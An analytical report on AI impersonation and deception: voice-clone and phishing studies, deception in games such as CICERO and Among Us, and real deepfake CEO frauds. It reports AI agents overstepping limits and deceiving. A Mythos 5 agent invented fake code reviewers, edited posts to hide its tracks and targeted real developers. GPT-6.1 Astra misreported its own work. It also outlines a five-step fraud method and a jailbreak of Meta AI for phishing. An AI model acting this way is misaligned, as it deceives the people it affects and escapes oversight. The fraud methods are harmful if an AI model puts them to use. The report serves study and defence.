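To pass as human, an AI that speaks has to get the voice right as well as the words. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people and asked whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Listeners mistook nine AI voice systems for humans 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They also mistook real people for machines 13% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese.

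Mistaking real people for machines makes it hard to stay vigilant. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake, and someone spots fakes as well as the English listeners did. In 1,000 calls, she will probably catch the fake, but she will also accuse about 130 real callers of being machines. Few people would keep this up for long, and as they became less suspicious, they would miss more fakes.

The systems' answers generally made sense, but their delivery revealed that they were AI. Their rhythm was too regular, their emotions were unconvincing, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Listeners with the most experience of AI judged 79% of the recordings correctly, compared with 64% for those with the least. Jones and Bergen found no such difference in their text games.

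These results probably underestimate what a fraudster can do with a voice clone. When software converts live speech into somebody else's voice, the fraudster supplies the pauses and emotion himself. He can also use background noise to hide the remaining flaws. In ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*, Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future describes callers who add sirens or station announcements so that victims blame a bad line for anything that sounds strange. This is a practitioner's account, not an experiment, but it fits what Li and colleagues found, since a noisy line would hide missing breaths.

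Li and colleagues also didn't imitate anyone the listeners knew. Familiarity could make listeners harder or easier to fool. A mother knows how her son talks, but once she thinks she has recognised his voice, she may stop checking. The security company McAfee claims that three seconds of audio are enough for an 85% voice match, according to ITPro. That figure describes how similar the clone is to the original, not the share of mothers who would believe it.

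### Phishing emails

Phishing messages try to get people to click a link or hand over a password. The sender often poses as a company or colleague, and the recipient may never think about who or what wrote the message. Researchers therefore count clicks instead of asking people whether an AI wrote it.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested phishing emails on 112 participants. Emails by GPT-4 attracted more clicks than generic ones but far fewer than emails that people had designed using expert rules about hasty judgements. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which AI did as well as human experts. Letting a person correct the AI's emails raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test inside a large educational organisation, where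 some of the emails seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor.

| Trial | Clicks on generic emails | Clicks on human-written emails | Clicks on AI-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | – | 10% | 13% |

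The trials had different participants and emails, so the table can't show how fast AI improved. In the second trial, the AI's emails attracted more than four times as many clicks as the generic ones. This is probably the most important comparison, because AI makes it cheap to write to thousands of people individually.

People who click on a fraudulent email do not always go on to be defrauded. In the organisation, people opened about two-thirds of the emails, whether AI or a human had written them. They clicked on 13% of the AI's emails but entered data in response to only 5%, compared with 10% and just under 4% for the human-written emails. With about 700 emails of each kind, AI's small lead could easily be due to chance.

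*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a trial with 108 older people, recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each received one to three AI-written emails, and some clicked the link. Meta AI wrote one of the successful emails without a refusal or a warning, although the request stated a malicious purpose. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious, and members of a computer club may know more about email than most people their age. Anyone who clicked was taken to a page explaining the study, so the trial didn't measure who would have lost money.

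### Why real victims may be easier or harder to fool

Most of these experiments differ from real life most clearly in that participants are warned they may be dealing with a machine. A Turing test judge is trying to spot one, which an accountant answering a routine phone call has no reason to do. Laboratory detection rates are therefore probably too high for unsuspecting people. Urgency makes detection even harder, because a caller who says that a payment must go out before five o'clock leaves the accountant no time to question the voice.

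On the other hand, the judges had little or nothing to lose. Someone who is about to send her savings to a stranger has much more reason to be careful, and she can hang up, ask a neighbour or ring the bank. Few of the experiments let judges do anything like this. They measured whether people believed the impostor, but a fraudster also needs people to act on that belief.

A prior relationship should make impersonation harder, since friends share memories that an impostor may not have. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another team's experiment, in which imitations of a real person failed with his acquaintances but did far better with strangers. But many frauds don't involve a prior relationship. Most customers have never spoken to the person who calls from their bank's security department, so an impostor only has to pass as a stranger who knows a few facts about their account. AI is better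 at this than at imitating someone the customer knows.

Romance and investment scams can go on for weeks, so a 15-minute chat is a poor test of how well AI could carry them out. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would be more informative. More time gives the AI more chances to contradict itself. If each conversation carried a 5% risk of exposing the AI, only about one scam in five would go undetected through 30 conversations (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

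That calculation may be too optimistic, because the risk of detection probably falls as the victim comes to trust the scammer. In the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. A human scammer may also get tired or feel guilty. Jones and Bergen point out in their earlier review that language models don't face the social and emotional consequences that discourage people from lying.

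### What one contact is worth to a fraudster

Fraudsters can make money even if their success rate is far below the rates in these experiments. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of contacts succeed and each success brings in $400. The average contact is worth $4. A fraudster who pays a human caller $5 per contact loses $1 per contact on average, while one who pays ten cents per contact for an AI makes $3.90.

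Ten cents is plausible for an email or a short chat, but a careful imitation costs more. The system that imitated Wellyanto cost about four cents per reply and sent about 14 messages per game, for a total of roughly 55 cents. At that price, the fraud would still make $3.45 per contact.

The gain from AI depends on how much money the victim has:

| Gain per victim | Value of a contact at 1% success | Profit with a $5 caller | Profit with a $0.10 AI |
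|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50.00 | $45.00 | $49.90 |
| $400 | $4.00 | −$1.00 | $3.90 |
| $50 | $0.50 | −$4.50 | $0.40 |
| $5 | $0.05 | −$4.95 | −$0.05 |

AI adds little to the profit on each call to a rich victim, because human callers could already defraud rich people profitably. It makes a much bigger difference for poorer people, who become worth defrauding for the first time. A call by a human is profitable only if the victim will lose more than $500, while for a call by an AI the threshold is $10. Leslie expects the same to happen with companies, where callers may begin to target small suppliers and regional finance teams.

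Cheap contacts also help people who aren't very good at fraud. With $400 at stake, a fraudster using AI breaks even if one contact in 4,000 succeeds, so even a clumsy scheme can make money. AI may also produce schemes that aren't clumsy, since its emails attracted as many clicks as the experts' did in the 2024 trial. Criminals who can't clone a voice themselves can pay someone else to do it. According to ITPro, Recorded Future found criminals selling voice cloning as a service as early as 2023.

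Experienced gangs gain too, because they can now contact many more rich people than their callers had time for. So AI brings in newcomers without necessarily hurting the gangs that already run the business.

The newcomers may make fraud less profitable for one another. If dozens of fake banks contact the same person every week, she will stop believing any bank that contacts her, including her own. If a successful scam brings in $400, a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.02% would reduce the average return per contact to eight cents, which is less than the AI costs. Fraudsters also have to collect the money and hide where it came from. If that costs $60 per victim, nobody will bother with a victim who has only $50 to lose, however cheap the conversation is.

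Defenders could also make each contact more expensive. If a fraudster needed a new phone number for every call and each number cost $4, he would lose ten cents per contact on the $400 victims but still make $45.90 per contact on the $5,000 ones. A higher price for phone numbers would therefore protect poorer people but do very little for the rich. To protect the rich at that price, defenders would have to cut the success rate to below about one in 1,200, for example by requiring a second person to approve large payments.

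## AI systems that deceive in games, tests and live use

In the impersonation experiments, a person always decided that the AI should pretend to be someone. An AI that took power for itself would have to deceive people without being told to, and gain something from it. Games are a convenient place to look for that gain because every game has a clear winner.

### CICERO's promises

In *Diplomacy*, a game based largely on negotiation, players make promises in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so nobody can enforce a deal. In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, a program that beat human experts at the game, as an honest player. Its developers had trained it on a "truthful" subset of past games and taught it to send messages that matched its planned moves. They called it "largely honest and helpful" and claimed that it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

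Park and colleagues dispute this in *AI Deception*, based on the game records. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to trick England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and told the human playing Russia that it had expected to be betrayed first.

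Meta's training method could explain some of CICERO's broken promises. A message can match the program's planned moves when it is sent, and the program can still find a better plan next turn. But this doesn't explain the promise to England, which CICERO made after it had already made its plan with Germany.

These records refute the claim that CICERO never backstabbed anyone. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it was "largely honest", because Park and colleagues give examples of deception but not how often it occurred. CICERO won the game against England with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and Park and colleagues think its deception helped. That is plausible, but CICERO was also good at planning moves, and one game can't show how well it would have done with the same tactics but without lying.

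### Impostors among AI players

More recent experiments use social deduction games, in which a few players have a secret role and the others try to identify them. In *Among Us*, crewmates do small jobs around a spaceship while impostors kill them one at a time. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their jobs or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win by killing enough crewmates.

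Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play 2,054 games of a text version of *Among Us*, each with five crewmates and two impostors. The models were given the rules but no advice on how to deceive, and they still came up with tricks. One impostor killed a player and then called an emergency meeting, after writing in its private reasoning that this would shift attention away from itself.

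The researchers scored the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model has one rating for deception, from its games as an impostor, and another for detection, from its games as a crewmate. If an impostor has a rating of *I* and the crewmates have an average rating of *C*, the impostor's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((*C* − *I*)/400)). A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. An impostor with a 64% chance gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

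Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had much higher deception ratings than the other models but about the same detection ratings as smaller and simpler models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection.

The ratings may exaggerate this difference. An impostor is one of two on its team, while a crewmate is one of five and may have four weak teammates. Even a very good detective would therefore affect the result less, which would push the detection ratings closer together. Crewmates can also win without detecting anyone, by finishing their jobs. The researchers ran another 400 games in which a single model played each side, which avoids mixed teams. Llama 3.3 did better as the impostors, and Phi-4, a much smaller model, did better as the crewmates. This supports their conclusion, but they tested only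 two models this way, and neither is a reasoning model. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so these games can't show whether the gap has grown since.

Deception is much easier to detect for someone who can look inside the model. The researchers trained a simple statistical detector on Phi-4's internal activity, using examples from outside the game. Given one deceptive and one honest statement from the game, it would score the deceptive one higher about 98% of the time. The other players saw only the words. Outside a game, whoever runs the model would have this advantage, and the person hearing the lie wouldn't.

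### Whether lying wins the game

In *Among Us*, a model can win as an impostor by killing at the right moment, even if it talks badly. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied the talk itself in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2, and had another model classify what the players said.

Impostors won substantially more often than crewmates, but they rarely told outright lies. About 91% of the deceptive statements were equivocations, such as admitting to being near the scene but claiming not to have really seen what happened. Only about 2% were false statements of fact. Deceptive talk of every kind was more common in games where the players ejected more people, but it had no reliable link to who won. The amount of talking also made little difference to the outcome, and crews won by turning their discussions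 into successful votes.

One explanation is that safety training discourages plain falsehoods more than vague or evasive answers. But honest players who aren't sure what they saw also hedge, so some of what was counted as deception may have been ordinary uncertainty. Llama 3.2 is a weak model by 2026 standards, and a model that was better at lying might have gained more from it.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) takes another approach to separating talk from the rest of the game. It uses Mafia, which is essentially the same game as Werewolf. Two secret mafia members choose a victim each night, and the group tries to identify them. Afterwards, a language model reads the transcript and guesses who the two were. The researchers treat fewer correct guesses as a sign of better deception, and they can compare games among AI agents with games among people. This measure could overrate AI players, which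 may be hard to tell apart simply because they all write alike.

### Why a game is not an institution

The rules can matter as much as the skill of the players. In a pilot for *Lies We Can See* (2026), the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, controlled both sides of a visual version of *Among Us*. The researchers changed only the number of crewmates:

| Impostors | Crewmates | Games won by impostors |
|---|---|---|
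| 2 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 of 5 |

Five games per row is a tiny sample, but Milkowski and Weninger's larger experiment had similar results. Adding impostors sharply reduced the crew's chances of winning, and adding crewmates raised them slightly.

Unlike crewmates, institutions can change their own rules and punish an impostor afterwards. A company that loses money to an impostor can require a second signature, and a court can demand documents or postpone its decision. To dominate, an impostor that wins power must also survive repeated attempts to remove it. An impostor that wins 60% of its games has less than a 1% chance of winning ten in a row (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).

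On the other hand, crewmates are looking for an impostor, like the judges in a Turing test, so games may make deception look harder than it is. Apart from CICERO's opponents, the players in these experiments were other AI systems, so the win rates are very weak evidence about influence over people.

### Deception that nobody asked for

An AI playing an impostor in *Among Us* deceives because the role requires it. Testing whether AI deceives without such a role is harder, because a language model needs a prompt to do anything, and the prompt may give it a reason to deceive.

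In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) adapted tasks that psychologists use with children. He first checked whether ten models could follow a false belief. For example, someone looking for an expensive object has just received directions to the wrong room, and the model has to predict which room that person will search. GPT-4 answered correctly in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the task.

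In one test, a burglar asks a model which room contains an expensive object. The model knows the answer and must choose which room to point out. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98% of the time. In a similar task, it put a misleading label on a box every time. GPT-2 XL, a much older model, chose the deceptive option about half the time, as random guessing would.

But Hagendorff's prompt gave the model the goal of stopping the burglar, and most people would also lie to a burglar. ChatGPT often declined to answer until he changed the prompt. The experiment is good evidence that these models could work out how to mislead someone, but hardly any evidence that they would do so in ordinary use.

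Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of the later research has the same weakness. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision disability to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and used the site on GPT-4's behalf. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the prompts encouraged the lie.

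In another well-known experiment, a model found out about an employee's affair and blackmailed him. The researchers acknowledged that their scenario had left the model no other way to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare such experiments to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another dessert is better. Nobody would call it scheming if the model sometimes recommended the second one. They want researchers to test the same conflict with a harmless story, report how often the behaviour occurs and compare it with a control condition.

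The criticism is a convincing objection to claims about how often AI deceives people. It is less reassuring about the risk, because real jobs also involve conflicting goals and pressure to get results. A test's relevance depends on how closely it resembles the job, and many of these test scenarios were very contrived.

### Fake reviewers in a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, encountered an unscripted case in a hacking challenge it had set for AI agents on a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters to measure what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, though nobody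 had told them to deceive anyone.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. These figures shouldn't be treated as rates of deception, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. OpenAI describes Sol's two actions as technical attempts to get into the simulated network, so the evidence about deceiving people comes from Mythos 5.

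The most serious case lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but only the maintainers can approve them. The agent researched the maintainers and created several fake identities. One fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review (The Decoder, *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, 2026). When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

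The agent also tried to get other people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code by sending them messages and files. It mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Inventing reviewers is similar to how the politician's assistant in the takeover argument makes one false claim seem to come from several sources. Open-source projects rely on second opinions, and an AI can invent any number of them. In this case the invented opinions weren't enough, because the person making the decision could judge the code itself.

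We can't tell from one refusal how persuasive the agent was. If 49 out of 50 maintainers would refuse, an agent that approached 50 projects would still, on average, find one that accepted. Maintainers might warn each other before the agent reached that many, and GitHub, which hosted the project, helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

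Summerfield and colleagues' objections apply to part of this evidence. There were few cases and no control group, and a hacking challenge encourages a model to act like an attacker. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside it. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. And unlike the affair in the blackmail experiment, the fake reviewers weren't written into the scenario.

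### Whether the model took it for a simulation

AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent treated the people it contacted as characters in a test. If it did, the same model might behave better when the people were clearly real.

Anthropic examined this possibility after a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The researchers then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that this wasn't a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and still attacked. This test is closer to the comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and it suggests that the model's claim to be in a simulation was more an excuse than the reason for the attack.

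Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found three such incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. In one, an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. In another, an internal prototype newer than Mythos 5 concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better, and these were mainly break-ins to computers, so they provide little evidence about influence over people.

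### GPT-6.1 Astra and false reports of work

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly been more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

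The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions. This might be one reason a more capable agent would deceive more, since an agent that gives up early has less to hide.

Here the people at risk of deception are the agent's own users. A false report only has to convince them that the work went as planned, so that they leave the agent alone and it keeps whatever access it has. If an agent misreports 2% of 1,000 tasks and its supervisor checks 50 of the 1,000 at random, she should expect to find one false report and miss 19.

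Without published rates, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra misled users often or only slightly more often than the model before it. OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it plans to look for the cause and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, with training that rewards the right behaviour. That training will depend on how well OpenAI can check what its agents did. If it can't tell an accurate report from a convincing false one, it may reward both.

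## Fraud against companies and individuals: cases, statistics and surveys

In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, an AI agent invented reviewers to vouch for its code, but the maintainer still rejected the code. Human fraudsters have had far more success with the same trick. On 5 November 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men of stealing more than $129 million from companies. The group allegedly posed as chief executives, then as lawyers who confirmed what the chief executives had said.

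### The New York indictment

CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that police arrested Jacob Soall and Sharon Hazan in Spain and Guy Sheetrit in the UK, and that US requests for their extradition are pending. Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies between July 2024 and February 2026. No court has tested the evidence yet, and Sheetrit's lawyers say he had no part in the scheme.

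The alleged method, as Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes it, had five steps:

1. The group looked for accounting staff who could approve large transfers.
2. It sent one of them a message in the chief executive's name, sometimes through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign. The message described a confidential deal, often an acquisition, and asked the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement.
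3. It arranged a phone or video call in which AI reproduced the chief executive's voice and sometimes their face.
4. The fake chief executive sent the employee to a lawyer at an international law firm. The group generally took the names of real lawyers in these firms' European offices, but the employee spoke to another impostor.
5. The fake lawyer told the employee to wire the money to an account that the group controlled.

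The Justice Department says the lawyer's role was "to further make the employee believe that the financial transaction was real" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, 2026). An employee who looked up the lawyer would have found that both the person and the firm existed.

An employee could still have checked the request by asking a colleague. Soall allegedly had a handwritten script, "Lawyer Call", to deal with this, and Ynetnews' *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* describes part of it. The lawyer would explain that the company being acquired was publicly traded, so talking about the deal could raise suspicions of insider trading. If the employee asked why colleagues hadn't heard about the deal, the lawyer would say they hadn't signed nondisclosure agreements yet. Real acquisitions do require this kind of secrecy, so an employee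 who knew the rules might have found the request more believable.

In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank believed the impostors' story and authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million. Back-office staff, who had not spoken to the impostors, stopped the payment before the money left the bank.

Other companies lost their money. The Pulse of NH's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* gives the six losses that prosecutors list:

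| Alleged victim | Loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, UK | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. If the other victims lost as much on average, there were about 24 victims altogether. "Thousands" of targets means at least 2,000, so the group would have succeeded with no more than about 1.2% of the companies it approached. The rate would be higher if the unlisted losses were smaller and more numerous.

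Even a success rate this low would have been very profitable. If the callers approached 2,000 companies, $129 million comes to about $64,500 per company, and if they approached 5,000, about $25,800. At those amounts, AI's low cost per contact would hardly have mattered. If AI made a difference, it was by getting more employees to believe the call.

### Fideuram and the chain of command

The best-documented case of 2026 is the fraud against Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. On 23 February, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from an unknown number. The sender claimed to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, and said a lawyer would call about buying a foreign bank.

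The sender also explained why such a strange request should go through Fideuram, saying that if Intesa bought the bank directly, the news might leak and the markets regulator might block the deal. According to Open's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), Molesini found this plausible because a leak had derailed another acquisition months earlier.

The "lawyer" then phoned. The fraudsters had cloned the voice of Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer Molesini knew, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Molesini received eleven documents, including a confidentiality agreement and a power of attorney with what looked like Messina's signature.

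As non-executive chairman, Molesini didn't run the bank's daily business, so an order from him to move €95 million might have surprised the treasury. The fraudsters prepared for this too. La Verità's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* reports that someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive contacted the head of treasury the same day and said that Molesini would call to arrange urgent, confidential transfers.

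When Molesini called, the voice was his own. Software that detects cloned voices would have found nothing wrong with the call, and an identity check would only have confirmed that he was the chairman. The fraudsters had deceived Molesini himself, and their order then passed down through the bank's real hierarchy. La Verità points out that a phone call to the real Messina or Nastasi could have exposed the fraud.

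Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, helped by a warning from a Portuguese bank. Molesini tried to identify the fake lawyer by keeping him talking, but failed. A Chinese bank froze more than €40 million, and an Italian judge ordered the seizure of another €13 million in Portugal. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the amount recovered at about €53 million and the amount still missing at €36 million, citing two unnamed sources. The judge's order puts the loss at €39.5 million, of which investigators traced more than €36 million to two bitcoin wallets. These figures don't add up exactly to €95 million, but the fraudsters seem to have lost more than half of what they stole.

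### Other kinds of borrowed authority

In 2024, fraudsters impersonated Arup's chief financial officer and several other people from the company on a video call, and an employee then sent them about $25 million. Hong Kong police said the employee had been suspicious of the first message because it asked for a secret transaction. Those doubts went away after the call. An executive's request for secrecy looks much less odd when other colleagues already seem to know about the deal.

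In 2025, fraudsters imitated the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million abroad, which the authorities later recovered, according to Reuters.

Crosetto couldn't have ordered Moratti to pay the way a chief executive can order an accountant to. But a minister can plausibly claim to know about a secret hostage negotiation, and a citizen can't easily check. The claim also gave Moratti a moral reason to help. Unlike a company that requires two signatures, a rich individual may be able to send a million euros without anyone else's approval.

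Remote workers from North Korea use stolen American identities to get and keep jobs at companies. Helpers in the US often keep the company's laptop at home so that the worker seems to be logging in from there. Once hired, the impostor has an employee's salary, passwords and access to colleagues. AI can swap the worker's face in the video interview or help them write fluent English, but the scheme still needs someone to receive the laptop.

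Compliance Alliance has republished a Justice Department account of one group of cases in Georgia. US companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went to workers overseas. Two of the Americans who helped them earned at least $3,450 and $4,500, together well under 1% of the total. In a related case, a Ukrainian man, Oleksandr Didenko, pleaded guilty over a scheme to steal Americans' identities and sell them to overseas workers.

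The salaries are small compared with €95 million, but the access may be worth more to a government than the money. The impostors in the Fideuram case had influence for a few hours before the bank became suspicious, whereas a worker whom nobody suspects can read internal documents for months while drawing a salary.

Some impostors only want information. Forbes Italia reports that criminals broke into a certified email account at Italy's interior ministry and used it to send the financial company Revolut a fake request from investigators. Revolut handed over files on about 700 customers. The criminals didn't need a cloned voice, because the request came from a genuine government account and Revolut's staff were used to obeying such requests.

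### What the cloned voice added

Criminals were already running this kind of fraud before voice clones became cheap. In 2018, the Italian engineering company Maire Tecnimont lost $18.6 million after receiving false emails and dealing with a supposed lawyer. The money went to China and Hong Kong. The same method cost the gambling company Sisal €5.5 million a year later. La Verità notes the resemblance to the Fideuram case but reports no known link between the cases.

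Even without adjusting for inflation, Maire Tecnimont lost more than any of the six companies in the New York list. The older methods of romance fraud and false business emails have also brought in large sums. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian National Pleads Guilty to Series of Multi-Million Dollar Business Email Compromise* describes schemes that cost victims more than $50 million. These cases make it hard to argue that AI created the opportunity for this kind of fraud.

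The newer cases suggest that AI is most useful to fraudsters when the victim already knows the person being impersonated. An accountant has probably heard the chief executive speak, so the New York group allegedly cloned that voice, but the accountant had probably never heard the lawyer, so a confident person with a script might have been enough for that role. At Fideuram, the fraudsters impersonated Messina by text and cloned the voice of a lawyer whom Molesini knew.

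This fits with the experiments in which friends found impostors harder to spot than one might expect, but it doesn't show how much money AI added. For example, if the New York group had succeeded with 1.2% of companies using cloned voices, and would have succeeded with 0.6% by email alone, AI would account for half of the alleged $129 million. If the rate without AI had been 1%, it would account for about a sixth. To measure the difference, investigators would need to compare similar attempts with and without a cloned voice, including failed attempts, which criminals don't publish.

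It can be difficult to establish that a fraudster used AI. A victim can report that a voice sounded like their boss, but a good mimic or a bad phone line might also explain that. Stronger evidence would be a recording, software on a suspect's computer, a payment to a voice-cloning service or a confession. The New York indictment doesn't identify the AI tools that the group allegedly used. In the Fideuram case, the fraudsters deleted their conversations and documents, according to Open.

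Victims and reporters also have reasons to emphasise AI. A manager would probably rather admit to being fooled by advanced technology than to skipping a phone call to check the request. Reuters called the Fideuram case an "AI messaging scam" in its headline, although the reported use of AI was in the lawyer's call and a person could have written the WhatsApp message without AI.

### What official figures can show

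Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, is an older form of the same crime. The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2024 lists 21,442 complaints of this kind, with losses of about $2.8 billion. That is about $130,000 per complaint, compared with an average of $5.3 million for the six losses in the New York indictment.

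Spread evenly over time, the $129 million in the indictment comes to about $77 million a year, less than 3% of the business email losses reported to the FBI in 2024. So even one of the largest alleged AI frauds is a small part of a crime that was already very common.

Reported losses from business email compromise fell slightly in 2024, from about $2.9 billion in 2023. If cloned voices had quickly made companies much easier to rob, those losses would probably have risen. But most of the frauds described here happened later, and voice clones have improved since, so the comparison is evidence only about the early years.

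Figures for individuals look more worrying. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports from US consumers, counted $12.5 billion in losses in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. The number of reports hardly changed, but 38% of people who reported a fraud had lost money, up from 27%.

That pattern could come from more convincing AI impostors, a change in which victims report fraud, or a shift towards investment scams, where people often lose money before they realise anything is wrong. The figures cover every kind of consumer fraud, and the rise can't be attributed to AI without knowing what tools the fraudsters used.

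A separate count of AI fraud would still depend on what victims noticed. It would miss many scam emails written by AI, because recipients can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written email. It might also include frauds that didn't use AI, if victims who have read about deepfakes mistake human callers for them. Nobody knows which error is larger.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys can pick up attempts that companies never report to the police. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed chief information security officers about the previous 12 months. According to Help Net Security, 41% said someone had used a deepfake on an audio call with an employee of their company at least once, and 36% said the same about video calls.

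These numbers are high, but they are counts of companies rather than calls. Suppose each employee has a one in 20,000 chance per year of receiving a deepfake call that the company notices. A company with 100 employees would then have a 0.5% chance of recording an incident each year, while one with 10,000 employees would have a 39% chance. A survey of large companies could therefore find that many have recorded deepfake calls even if almost no employees receive one.

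The survey also counted incidents whether or not the company lost money. An employee who recognizes a fake call and hangs up adds as much to the 41% as one who sends $5 million. The survey also misses deepfakes that nobody noticed, which were the most successful.

Gartner sells research and advice on security, so it has a commercial interest in executives worrying about new threats. Companies that sell deepfake detection have an even more direct one. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, but a survey that found no problem wouldn't help them sell their products. The most useful evidence they could publish would be the share of suspected calls that specialists confirmed as synthetic and the share that led to a payment.

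### Organised groups and newcomers

An impostor also has to collect the money and keep it. The New York group allegedly received payments in the US and eight other countries before converting them to cryptocurrency. Fideuram's missing money passed through Malta, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and a Canadian transfer service. An impostor who can clone a voice in a few minutes still needs contacts or experience to find accounts that can receive several million euros without the bank asking questions.

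According to prosecutors, Hazan claimed to have laundered more than $400 million in three years and called himself "number one all over the world" among professional launderers. He may have been exaggerating to impress a customer. The amount is about three times the whole alleged theft, so if the claim is true, most of his business came from elsewhere. Launderers like him could profit from many gangs at once, including new ones that know how to use AI but not how to hide money.

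Investigators in Milan say almost €4 million of the Fideuram money went to one suspect, a 48-year-old man. That is about a tenth of what they traced to the bitcoin wallets. La Verità reports that his identity may be false, and investigators are still looking for the other suspects. His role isn't clear enough to tell whether the money was a launderer's fee or an organiser's share.

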